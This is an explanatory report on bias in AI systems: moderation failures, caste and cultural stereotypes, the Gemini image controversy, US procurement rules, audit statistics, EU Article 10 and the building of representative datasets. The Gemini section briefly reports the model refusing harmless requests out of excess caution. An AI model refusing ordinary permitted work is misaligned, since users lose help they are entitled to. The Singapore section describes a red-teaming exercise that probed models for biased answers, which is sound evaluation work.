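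BSR found that Meta removed too many posts in Arabic and too few in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. According to the free-expression network IFEX, BSR attributed the under-removal of Hebrew posts largely to the lack of a Hebrew classifier.

The excessive removals in Arabic had several causes. The Intercept (2022) quotes BSR's view that the automated system probably reproduced the mistakes of human reviewers who lacked the necessary knowledge of language and culture. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Each wrongful removal could add a "strike" to a user's record, and accumulated strikes made that user's posts less visible. An outsourced worker also blocked #AlAqsa, a hashtag that refers to a mosque in Jerusalem, because a group Meta had listed as terrorist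 has "al-Aqsa" in its name. Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users* adds that BSR found several cases of unintentional bias but no intentional bias.

This is the best-documented of these cases because BSR could see internal records, although Meta paid for the review. BSR linked part of the failure to the labels in the training data. Adding more Arabic posts labelled by the same reviewers would have taught the classifier the same mistakes. The case also shows that a group can be worse off when more technology is devoted to its language. A Hebrew classifier would have removed more Hebrew posts without restoring any Arabic ones.

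Meta promised to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more. It declined one and was assessing the other six, Lawfare reported. Meta (2025) was still publishing updates on this work more than three years later.

### Surnames and sewage

Caste is a hereditary ranking in South Asia, with Brahmins traditionally at the top and Dalits among the most oppressed. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) reports tests in which researchers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to complete sentences. ChatGPT often described a sewage cleaner as "Dalit" and a clever person as "Brahmin".

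David Sathuluri, the policy advocate who wrote the article, then gave a few prompts to Grok, Gemini and Claude. None of them named a Dalit when asked for the most intelligent engineer in an office. Asked who was doing "manual scavenging", the illegal but persistent practice of clearing human waste by hand, Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki". Valmiki is a surname associated with communities that have been forced into that work. The other two chose more general names, Kabir Verma and Ramesh Kumar.

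Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" when asked to polish an email from someone who had introduced himself as "a Dalit researcher". Grok was more likely to keep the word. Claude kept it in one person's biography on one run and deleted it from another person's biography.

Sathuluri attributes the pattern to training data that reflect who has historically held which jobs. Such historical bias is a plausible cause, but his test can't separate the effects of the data from those of later training. The deletion of "Dalit" may well have a different cause from the engineers' surnames, since post-training could teach a model that professional writing leaves out a person's social background. The answers also varied between runs, which is another reason not to conclude much from a handful of prompts. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues similarly criticize earlier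 research for mostly measuring bias from single responses and concentrating on identities that matter in rich countries.

The benchmark *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests models on questions that only hint at a person's group. A bias score of 0 means no lean towards the stereotype. When the text did not contain enough information to answer, openly available models averaged 0.60 for caste, the highest score for any category, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the text did contain the answer, scores were between 0.03 and 0.14. The models therefore rely on the stereotype mostly when the text does not supply an answer, as when a user asks for a name to fill a blank.

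### Cats for Palestine

In April 2026 a user of the design service Canva tried Magic Layers, a feature that splits a flat image into editable parts. It changed the slogan "Cats for Palestine" to "Cats for Ukraine". Others reproduced the change, but the feature left the word "Gaza" unchanged, according to Gizmodo's *Canva Admits Its AI Tool Removed 'Palestine' From Designs*. Particle.news' *Canva Fixes AI Tool That Replaced 'Palestine' With 'Ukraine'* reports that Canva apologised, fixed the fault, and began an audit to find the cause.

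The evidence linking this failure to training data is very weak. A model redrawing a slogan might replace an unusual phrase with a more common one, and "for Ukraine" was common in the years before. A filter on the word "Palestine" would also explain the failure, and would more easily explain why "Gaza" was unaffected.

Some users, including a reporter from The Verge, could not reproduce the swap, but the other users' reports could still be accurate. If the swap happened in one attempt out of five, someone who tried five times would have about a one in three chance of never seeing it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Canva may also have changed something before the reporter tried.

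Public complaints can't establish a failure rate because they show neither the total number of failures nor the number of attempts. A hundred complaints could follow from a thousand designs or a hundred million, and many people who saw the fault will have corrected the word without complaining. People are also more likely to report failures that make a striking picture or headline. For example, IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased' After AI Edits* (2026) reported a student's claim that AI edits to a Stanford dining advertisement had changed his race and gender. An assistant that suggests eggs and toast is unlikely to make the news, even if it does so millions of times a day. A collection of incidents is therefore also unrepresentative, and it probably under-represents people whose complaints don't reach journalists.

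### Gemini's Vikings

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that it seemed to refuse to draw white people. Some accused Google of anti-white bias. On 22 February the company stopped Gemini from drawing people at all.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) for pictures that were "inaccurate or even offensive". He gave two causes, which Businessworld quotes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. According to 9to5Google's *Google explains how it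 got Gemini image generation 'wrong'*, someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

The immediate cause of the false pictures was the tuning meant to make the generator show a range of people, not a shortage of examples. Almost all photographs of German soldiers in the 1940s show white men, so a generator that followed its data would have drawn white men. The training data were an indirect cause, because nobody would tune a generator to show a range of people if it already did so.

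The episode illustrates the difference between repairing training data and adding instructions afterwards. Suppose an image generator draws a white man in 90 of 100 pictures of "a doctor". Developers could repair the data by adding pictures of other doctors, or by training the model more often on the ones they already have. Either repair would change what the model associates with "doctor" and leave its associations with "Viking" mostly the same.

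Alternatively, they could have software attach an instruction such as "vary people's ethnicity" to every request. The instruction would apply to doctors and Vikings alike unless someone wrote an exception. Google's word "tuning" could refer to later training, an attached instruction or both. In each case, the mistake would be introducing a general preference for variety without limiting where it applied.

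Developers can write an instruction in minutes and withdraw it the same day, whereas repairing data means finding pictures and retraining. An instruction can also work where more balanced data might not, such as when a generator always draws the most likely kind of doctor. Exceptions are hard to write, though. A rule that exempts historical scenes would have prevented the Nazi soldiers, but it could also wrongly exempt a request for the cast of a modern musical about Vikings.

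Neither method determines how many of the doctors should be women or white. Developers have to choose a target either way, and that choice is less visible in a dataset than in an instruction. By August 2026, users were also making the opposite complaint about Gemini, accusing it of associating a Frenchman with coffee and an Algerian with the police, according to Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

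### From a picture to an executive order

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It describes pictures like Gemini's, in which "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributes these changes to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it calls one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies.

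The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the system.

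The practical rules are milder than the order's title. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document, or "card", about the model, the system or the data
- guidance for users
- a way to report outputs that break the principles

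Agencies can also ask for more, including system prompts (the standing instructions attached to users' requests), bias test results and, in some cases, a comparison of performance across languages. The rules exempt national security systems and models under free open-source licences, and they expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them. Lawyers writing on Mondaq point out that the rules don't ban any particular model. The rules are mandatory only for language models, even though the order's leading example is a set of pictures. Agencies should apply them to image generators "where practicable".

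Agencies have been putting this into contracts during 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its procurement policy in May. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, published a draft clause in March and revised it in June after industry objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision no longer names DEI as an example of dogma, and it gives vendors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before they owe anything. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon sent its buyers template wording on 20 October, which they can adapt to each purchase.

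### What each side counts as bias

The order's supporters see bias mainly as something developers add. The order's definition of DEI includes manipulating "racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It also includes discrimination, and the order's example is a model that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people. On this view, adjusting a model towards a preferred picture of society makes it less accurate, and Gemini's images of Vikings are good evidence that this can happen.

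Critics worry more about what a model has learned before anyone adjusts it. Brookings contrasts the order with one in which President Biden warned that AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argues that all training data is inherently biased and that models amplify the views most represented in it.

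Hickok supports the aim of neutral AI but doubts the enforcement. Vendors test their own models, complaints usually go to the vendor, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation complained that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. As of March 2026 the government was still expanding its use of Grok. If the rules allow that, critics have some reason to doubt that the rules apply equally to every ideology.

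Both sides can agree that a picture of a Black Nazi soldier is an error, because there are records of what those soldiers looked like. They disagree about requests such as "a doctor", where there is no such record to check against. The uncorrected picture reflects human decisions, even if nobody intended the result, because people chose the websites, filters and raters that produced it. Its supporters nevertheless tend to treat it as neutral. The critics' position is also incomplete, because a developer who knows that the default is skewed still doesn't know what to replace it with.

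The order's wording leaves more room to correct bias than its title suggests. It allows ideological judgments that users can readily see, so a company could probably comply while openly instructing its model to vary the doctors it describes. Its ban on intentional judgments largely doesn't cover unintentional biases. A vendor can also meet the minimum disclosure rules without revealing where its training text came from, so an agency could approve a model without learning that most of that text came from one country.

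## Auditing a system for this kind of bias

Unlike a collection of complaints, an audit can measure a failure rate, because the auditors choose the tests in advance, run them for several groups of people, and count both successes and failures. Suppose a consumer group in Lagos wants to audit the assistant that mistook akara for a fish.

### Choosing the groups and the questions

Auditors first decide which groups to compare and which harm to look for. If they are worried about wrong recipes, they can compare error rates for users in Nigeria and the United States. Treating eggs and toast as everyone's breakfast produces no errors to count, so to detect it they could ask the assistant for breakfast ideas many times without naming a country, and report how often each country's food comes up. They should vary the wording of the request, since small differences in wording changed models' answers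 to value questionnaires.

Every extra group adds to the work of an audit. Two sexes, six age bands and ten countries make 120 groups, and 100 questions for each makes 12,000. Auditors should also choose the groups before seeing any results. At the 5 per cent significance level, 20 independent comparisons between groups that don't differ have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" difference by luck (1 − 0.95²⁰).

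The test should use questions that people in each group would ask. Translating an American list of cooking questions into Yoruba would mostly test how well the assistant explains American food in Yoruba. Instead, a cook in Lagos and a cook in Ohio could each write 100 questions about everyday dishes and agree on how to mark the answers. One list may still be harder than the other, so both cooks could also ask a few shared questions, such as how long cooked rice keeps, each in their own words. If the Nigerian cook gets worse answers to those too, something besides unfamiliar dishes is contributing to the gap.

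### An average of 94.9 per cent

Suppose the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time for 99 per cent of its users, and 85 per cent of the time for the other 1 per cent, who live in Nigeria. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 85 = 94.9 per cent. This average doesn't show that users in Nigeria get wrong answers three times as often as the others. Closing the gap would raise the average by only 0.1 percentage points, so a team judged by the average has little reason to close it.

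The auditors don't know the true rates and have to estimate them from a sample. If they find accuracies a and b in two groups, with n and m questions, the 95 per cent interval for the gap is roughly

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m)

An interval calculated this way contains the true gap in about 95 of 100 repeated audits. With 100 questions per group and accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85, the interval is 10 ± 8.2 percentage points, or about 2 to 18.

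| Questions for other users | Questions for Nigerian users | 95% interval for a ten-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | −12 to 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 to 18 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 3 to 17 |
| 400 | 400 | 6 to 14 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 to 13 |

A random sample of 10,000 users, with about 100 Nigerians in it, measures the gap hardly better than 200 questions split equally. (The formula is crude for the ten Nigerians in the top row, but any method would give a very wide interval.)

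A small audit therefore can't distinguish a gap of 2 points, which might be tolerable, from one of 18, which would make the assistant a poor product in Nigeria. With 100 questions per group, the interval would also include zero in about one audit in three, even though the true gap is 10 points. The company could then truthfully announce that an audit had found no significant difference.

The formula assumes that every test is independent. If ten people each record ten spoken questions, and the correlation between results from the same speaker is 0.2, the 100 recordings provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). Adding speakers would help more than recording more questions from the same ten.

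### What an outsider can learn about causes

An outside auditor can change one thing at a time and see whether the answer improves. If the assistant fails on a spoken question about akara but answers the typed version well, the speech recogniser is probably at fault. If it fails on both but succeeds when the auditor adds "Nigerian bean fritters", it has some information about the dish but doesn't connect it with the name. If it succeeds only when the auditor pastes in a recipe, it probably lacks the facts or can't retrieve them. Auditors can use test accounts to make similar comparisons in recommender systems.

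These tests can't show at which stage the facts were lost. To find out, the developer can search the data before and after filtering, check who rated the answers, and retrain a model with the missing pages put back. Only the developer also knows how many people each failure affects. If 100 million users each ask one question and 1 per cent of them are Nigerian, a ten-point gap in accuracy means 100,000 extra wrong answers.

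Some auditors get access that ordinary outsiders don't. For example, Meta gave BSR internal records when it commissioned the review of its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. The AI Now Institute notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits and gives regulators and approved researchers more ways to obtain company data. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, this act and Britain's Online Safety Act have turned auditing from a research method into a legal requirement, and technology companies and traditional auditing firms will now develop the practice.

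A customer learns very little from the word "audited" alone, because it may refer to a check by the company's own staff, by a contractor it pays or by an independent organization. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini warn in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that audits remain poorly defined. A useful report would at least state who paid for the audit, what access the auditors had, which version of the system they tested, and how many tests they ran for each group.

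### Did naming companies make them improve?

Publishing an audit achieves little if the company ignores it. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested whether the three companies audited in *Gender Shades* had responded. The companies received the *Gender Shades* results in December 2017 and were publicly named in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini ran the companies' current programs on the same portraits of members of parliament. The table gives the difference in error rate between each program's worst and best groups.

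| Company | May 2017 (points) | August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |

All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates, but those rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making the programs worse for everyone else.

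Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. Amazon's mislabelled 31.4 per cent of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent. This suggests that being named in an audit matters, but nobody had run the test on these two companies in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose them at random. They picked Kairos because it had publicly engaged with *Gender Shades*, and Amazon because it promoted its software to the police.

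The pattern of improvement is somewhat better evidence. The largest gains were for the group the audit had highlighted, although that group also had the most room to improve. Microsoft wrote that it had changed its training data and testing to make the program work comparably across skin tones and genders. Publicity may even have influenced companies the audit didn't name. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that Kairos's chief executive said the research had inspired a new algorithm, which the company released in October, after the retest.

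When scoring programs, Raji and Buolamwini left out photographs in which the program found no face, so a program that often failed to detect darker faces could still have scored well. Leaving out a chatbot's refusals to answer would create the same problem, so auditors should report refusals for each group separately.

Repeating the test today would be difficult. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), Buolamwini's organisation, no longer distributes the portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them, as its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains. Researchers can't run a new program on the same faces, but they can reanalyse the original programs' errors using the results AJL has released.

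### Nine countries choose their own stereotypes

Cultural stereotypes are harder to audit than face classification. A face classifier can be tested on a fixed set of photographs with right answers, but outsiders may not recognise a stereotype. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised an exercise in red teaming, which means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies took part in person. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

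The experts first voted on which biases mattered most in their countries. Those from India ranked caste first. The South Korean experts included physical appearance, and the Vietnamese experts included age, because people in Vietnam may look down on the young rather than the old. Someone writing the list in the United States could easily have left out caste or tested for age bias against the old instead.

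They then tested four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Code names hid the models' identities, and each country tested three of them. The in-person teams worked in English and then in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese. The online round added Tamil. Participants had to write as ordinary users, not attackers. When they thought an answer was biased, they flagged it and gave a reason, and a trained annotator accepted or rejected the flag. Participants earned three points if they succeeded with one prompt, two points if they needed two prompts and one point if they needed three.

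One participant asked for a dialogue between three suitably named Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk man Siva and the drug user Razif. Singaporeans would recognize these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and each man's offence matches a local stereotype of his ethnic group. An auditor from elsewhere might have noticed the variety of names but not the stereotypes.

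In the in-person round, participants flagged 829 answers in English and 1,380 in regional languages. The table shows what share the annotators accepted.

| Type of bias | English (%) | Regional languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2 | 69.6 |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9 | 64.8 |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Wealth and social position | 46.2 | 66.2 |
| Concerns specific to a country | 44.3 | 77.3 |
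| All | 49.2 | 67.2 |

These figures measure how often an annotator agreed with a complaint, not how often a model gave a biased answer. In one place IMDA describes the 55.6 per cent as a share of "all prompts", but its table counts only flagged answers. The ranking of categories is also uncertain. By the formula above, the difference between race and gender in English is 8.4 points, with an interval of about −1 to 18.

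IMDA suggests, plausibly, that safeguards may work less well outside English. But part of the 18-point difference may come from stricter marking in English, because people affiliated with IMDA judged the English answers and each country's own annotator judged the others. IMDA also names the participants' language skills as an influence. A fairer test would give bilingual annotators the same prompts in both languages.

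Some prompts also forced a biased answer. A participant asked whether a person from Seoul, Jeolla or Gyeongsang was prettiest and begged the model to pick one. It picked Seoul, which was listed first. IMDA warns that models may choose the first option in such a list and recommends reversing the order. Other flags were debatable, such as one raised when a model suggested cities in Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner.

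Participants gave the models different prompts, so IMDA did not rank them. All four models are from 2024, which makes the results weak evidence about current products. The exercise is more useful for its locally recognisable examples, from which IMDA planned to build automatic tests.

A second exercise covered more countries, but it tested apps for leaks of confidential data rather than cultural bias, so it doesn't show whether the stereotypes have become rarer. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part and that the apps again behaved inconsistently across languages.

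### What Article 10 requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for the developers of systems that it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. The main rule on data is Article 10, and the amended text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. It covers the data used for training and for testing:

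- The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.
- They must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used.
- They must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, to the extent that the purpose requires it.
- The developer must examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.
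- The developer must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

A company that sells a CV-screening tool in Portugal could not safely rely on American CVs alone. The rule concerns the setting where the tool is used, so it doesn't require data from the whole world. But if many applicants in Portugal grew up in Brazil or Angola, the rule on groups of people could require data about them too.

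The article sets no minimum share for any group and no maximum gap in error rates. According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, a system trained and tested on data reflecting its setting is presumed to meet the geographical requirement. That presumption doesn't cover the duty to look for bias, since a model trained on plenty of local data can still reproduce an unfair local pattern.

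These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment cites delays in technical standards as one reason for easing the burden on companies.

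To compare error rates by ethnicity or religion, a company needs personal information whose use European law normally restricts. The amendment lets developers use this information, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias when other data wouldn't be enough. They can't pass it to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment also allows this for systems outside the high-risk class, which would normally include a general cooking assistant, but it doesn't require developers to test those systems.

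### Criticisms of audits

An audit finds gaps only between the groups that someone thought to compare. Photos of members of six parliaments could not show how Face++ handled Asian faces, and IMDA acknowledges that a few experts per country may not represent its cultures and languages. Auditors can reduce this problem by letting local people choose the categories and by publishing individual results so that others can regroup them. Privacy limits what can be published, since a company that relies on the European permission to use ethnic data could not share that data with outside researchers.

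Developers may also learn to pass the test without fixing the problem. If a company trains its assistant on the 100 questions from Lagos, the assistant could answer all of them correctly and still get 15 per cent of other Nigerian questions wrong. The best protection is to keep the questions private and write new ones for each round. Raji and Buolamwini's retest was partly protected because the companies had not received the portraits, though they could have collected them from the parliaments' websites. Outsiders can't check whether hidden questions are fair, so auditors could publish each set after using it. They could then run the old and new versions of a system on the next set, so that a change in difficulty isn't mistaken for progress.

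The most serious criticism of audits is that nobody is obliged to close the gaps they find. The companies named in *Gender Shades* acted without a court order, but they were selling similar products and the press was comparing them. A company with no close rival may feel less pressure. For high-risk systems, Article 10 will require appropriate measures against the biases it covers, though regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as appropriate. The consumer group in Lagos would have no such rule to invoke, but it could publish its results, name several assistants at once so that their makers compete, and announce when it will test them again.

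## Building and curating more representative datasets

Developers can do some curation with data they already have, by removing a filter, training a model on underrepresented languages more often or giving scarce examples more weight. These methods don't help when the material was never recorded digitally, as with much of what people know about akara. Someone then has to decide what to collect, from whom and on what terms, and do the collecting.

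### Datasheets and how people fill them in

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating conditions and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for datasets. The makers of a dataset would answer questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. If it is a sample, they should say whether it represents the larger set, for example in geographic coverage, and how they checked. They should also give the shares of any subpopulations they identify, and say whether people consented to the use of their data, whether they can withdraw that consent, and how much crowdworkers earned.

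In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman proposed a similar form for language data. According to Bender (2020), its headings include the language variety and the demographics of speakers and annotators. For example, if all the raters who marked comments "polite" or "rude" came from Ohio, a buyer in Lagos could learn this from the data statement.

Many datasets have no description. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 24,065 datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9 per cent had a description page with any text on it, although these accounted for 95 per cent of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded, 86 had every recommended section filled in, but the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1 per cent of the text.

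Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, read the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites. Ninety-five pages described tasks people had already used the data for, two named uses to avoid, and one mentioned an ethics review. Of the 38 pages for datasets about people, two covered consent. Dataset makers mostly supplied information that the site's form had a field for. For instance, links to papers that used the data appeared on nearly every page at two of the sites and on none at the other two. Adding a required question about geographic coverage would therefore be an easy way to improve documentation.

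NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has gone further by requiring a description in a machine-readable format for datasets submitted in 2026. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) found that 602 dataset papers covered an average of 64 per cent of the format's 30 fields. More than 90 per cent of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection. These figures look better than the earlier ones, but they don't establish a trend, because papers usually contain more detail than download pages. A language model extracted the information for 500 of the papers, and nobody checked its output.

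Arda and colleagues also offer software that drafts the description from a finished paper. Gebru and colleagues had argued against automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make people think before collecting data. A draft written afterwards may help users, but it comes too late to prompt that thinking.

Companies publish much less about the data behind their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall.

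None of these studies tested whether documentation leads to fairer models. A complete datasheet might persuade a developer in Lagos not to use a collection of American recipes, but it wouldn't add the missing Nigerian ones.

### Paying people to photograph their dustbins

Photographs from the web over-represent places where many people are online and things people consider worth showing, so pictures of objects such as dustbins are rare. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, avoided this by paying more than 4,500 people in six world regions, through the labelling firm Appen, for 61,940 new photographs of 40 kinds of object. Choosing words to describe the objects was harder than expected. For example, too few people sent pictures of stoves until the researchers defined a stove as any cooking surface.

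To test the effect on training, they retrained the last layer of an image model on 38,353 ImageNet photographs, and then on a set of the same size that included 29,820 photographs from GeoDE. Accuracy on other GeoDE photographs rose from 67 to 88 per cent. But it rose by 20 points even on those from Europe, so much of the gain probably came from learning what GeoDE's pictures look like, which makes the Dollar Street photographs a fairer test.

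| Dollar Street homes in | Trained on ImageNet (% correct) | Trained on ImageNet and GeoDE (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 45 | 55 |
| Asia | 58 | 68 |
| The Americas | 64 | 74 |
| Europe | 75 | 80 |

The gap between Africa and Europe narrowed from 30 points to 25, but accuracy fell for some objects, from 76 to 68 per cent for dustbins and from 89 to 85 per cent for stoves.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared how much individual pictures from Dollar Street and GeoDE help train a model to recognise objects. When tested on the rest of Dollar Street, a model trained on 250 of its pictures did as well as one trained on 3,000 GeoDE pictures. When tested on GeoDE, a model trained on all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures did worse than one trained on 250 GeoDE pictures. They take this as a sign that GeoDE's pictures are more useful for training,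 but both results also show how much it helps to train a model on pictures like those it will be used on.

GeoDE has gaps of its own. Contributors needed a smartphone, and most of the African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. The labels are also broad, so a photograph of akara would count as "plate of food" and wouldn't teach a model the dish's name.

The pictures cost about $0.87 each, or $54,000 in total, excluding the researchers' time. At that price, a billion pictures, the smallest collection in Wang and colleagues' scaling experiment, would cost $870 million. Commissioned photographs are affordable for testing models and for later training, but hardly for pretraining.

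### Photographs with consent

Pictures of people cost far more to collect. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a dataset that Sony's AI laboratory built to test AI systems for bias. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas, and 44.7 per cent of the pictures come from Africa. The subjects signed consent forms and described their own ancestry, age and pronouns. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony then tries to find a similar replacement. The median payment was 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

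The team bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent roughly $450,000 more on checks, legal work and software, a total of about $74 per image in the final set. They discarded 5,855 images for problems with consent or copyright forms, and 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person in the picture. Vendors paid more for people who were hard to find, which gave others a reason to pose as them. Contributors also had to pass a short English test, so the African and Asian participants are probably not typical of their countries.

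FHIBE's detailed descriptions can help developers find a remedy other than collecting more data. Three programs that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she" as a pronoun. Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety in these people's hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the program less sensitive to hair instead of gathering more women's faces. However, FHIBE's pictures are less varied than those from the web, and models did better with them on many tasks, so a test with FHIBE may understate how often a system fails.

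### Speech data from the people who speak the language

Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has built text datasets with native speakers since 2019. Several of the largest recent dataset releases contain speech. Some earlier African recordings consisted of religious texts, as *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) points out, and the language in those texts differs from the way people usually talk to a phone.

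*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a speech collection by Google and African partners. Speakers described pictures of familiar subjects in their own language, a method that the Indian project Vaani also uses. African Next Voices, which the Gates Foundation funds, has more than 9,000 hours of speech, according to *AfriVox-v2* (2026). It includes *Swivuriso*, which Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) recorded in South Africa, and a set in Bambara, a language of Mali.

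| Collection | Languages | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| WAXAL (for speech recognition) | 19 African languages | 14,100, of which 2,340 have transcripts |
| Swivuriso | 7 South African languages | 3,000 |
| NaijaVoices | Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba | 1,800 |
| African Next Voices, Bambara part | Bambara | 612 |
| Kōrero Māori | Māori | over 300 |

The best evidence of an effect is for WAXAL. Diack and colleagues further trained three existing speech recognisers on each language, then tested them on speakers left out of the training and on FLEURS, a separate set of sentences read aloud. The table gives average word error rates, which can exceed 100 per cent because a program can add words that nobody said.

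| Recogniser | WAXAL, before (%) | WAXAL, after (%) | FLEURS, before (%) | FLEURS, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 122.5 | 51.2 | 104.7 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3n | 98.1 | 43.4 | 83.8 | 62.1 |
| MMS | 51.2 | 42.3 | 36.5 | 42.4 |

Whisper and Gemma improved on FLEURS too, so they had learned more than the style of one collection. MMS got worse there, but Meta had originally trained it on FLEURS data, which gave it an advantage on that test. All three still get at least four words in ten wrong, which is too many for most uses.

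The choice of model also matters. After training on the same Malagasy recordings, Gemma had an error rate of 23 per cent and Whisper had one of 106 per cent. Whisper's errors came mostly from repeating the same words, which more data would probably not have fixed.

WAXAL includes Yoruba and Hausa only as studio recordings for building synthetic voices. NaijaVoices would be a better choice for a developer who wants an assistant to understand people speaking these languages in Lagos.

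Collections like these can be unrepresentative in new ways. Two thirds of Swivuriso's clips come from people aged 18 to 29, and 0.4 per cent from people aged 60 or over. The Bambara set leaves out regional accents and the mixing of languages to simplify training, according to *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025). That is defensible for a first dataset, but it excludes a lot of ordinary conversation.

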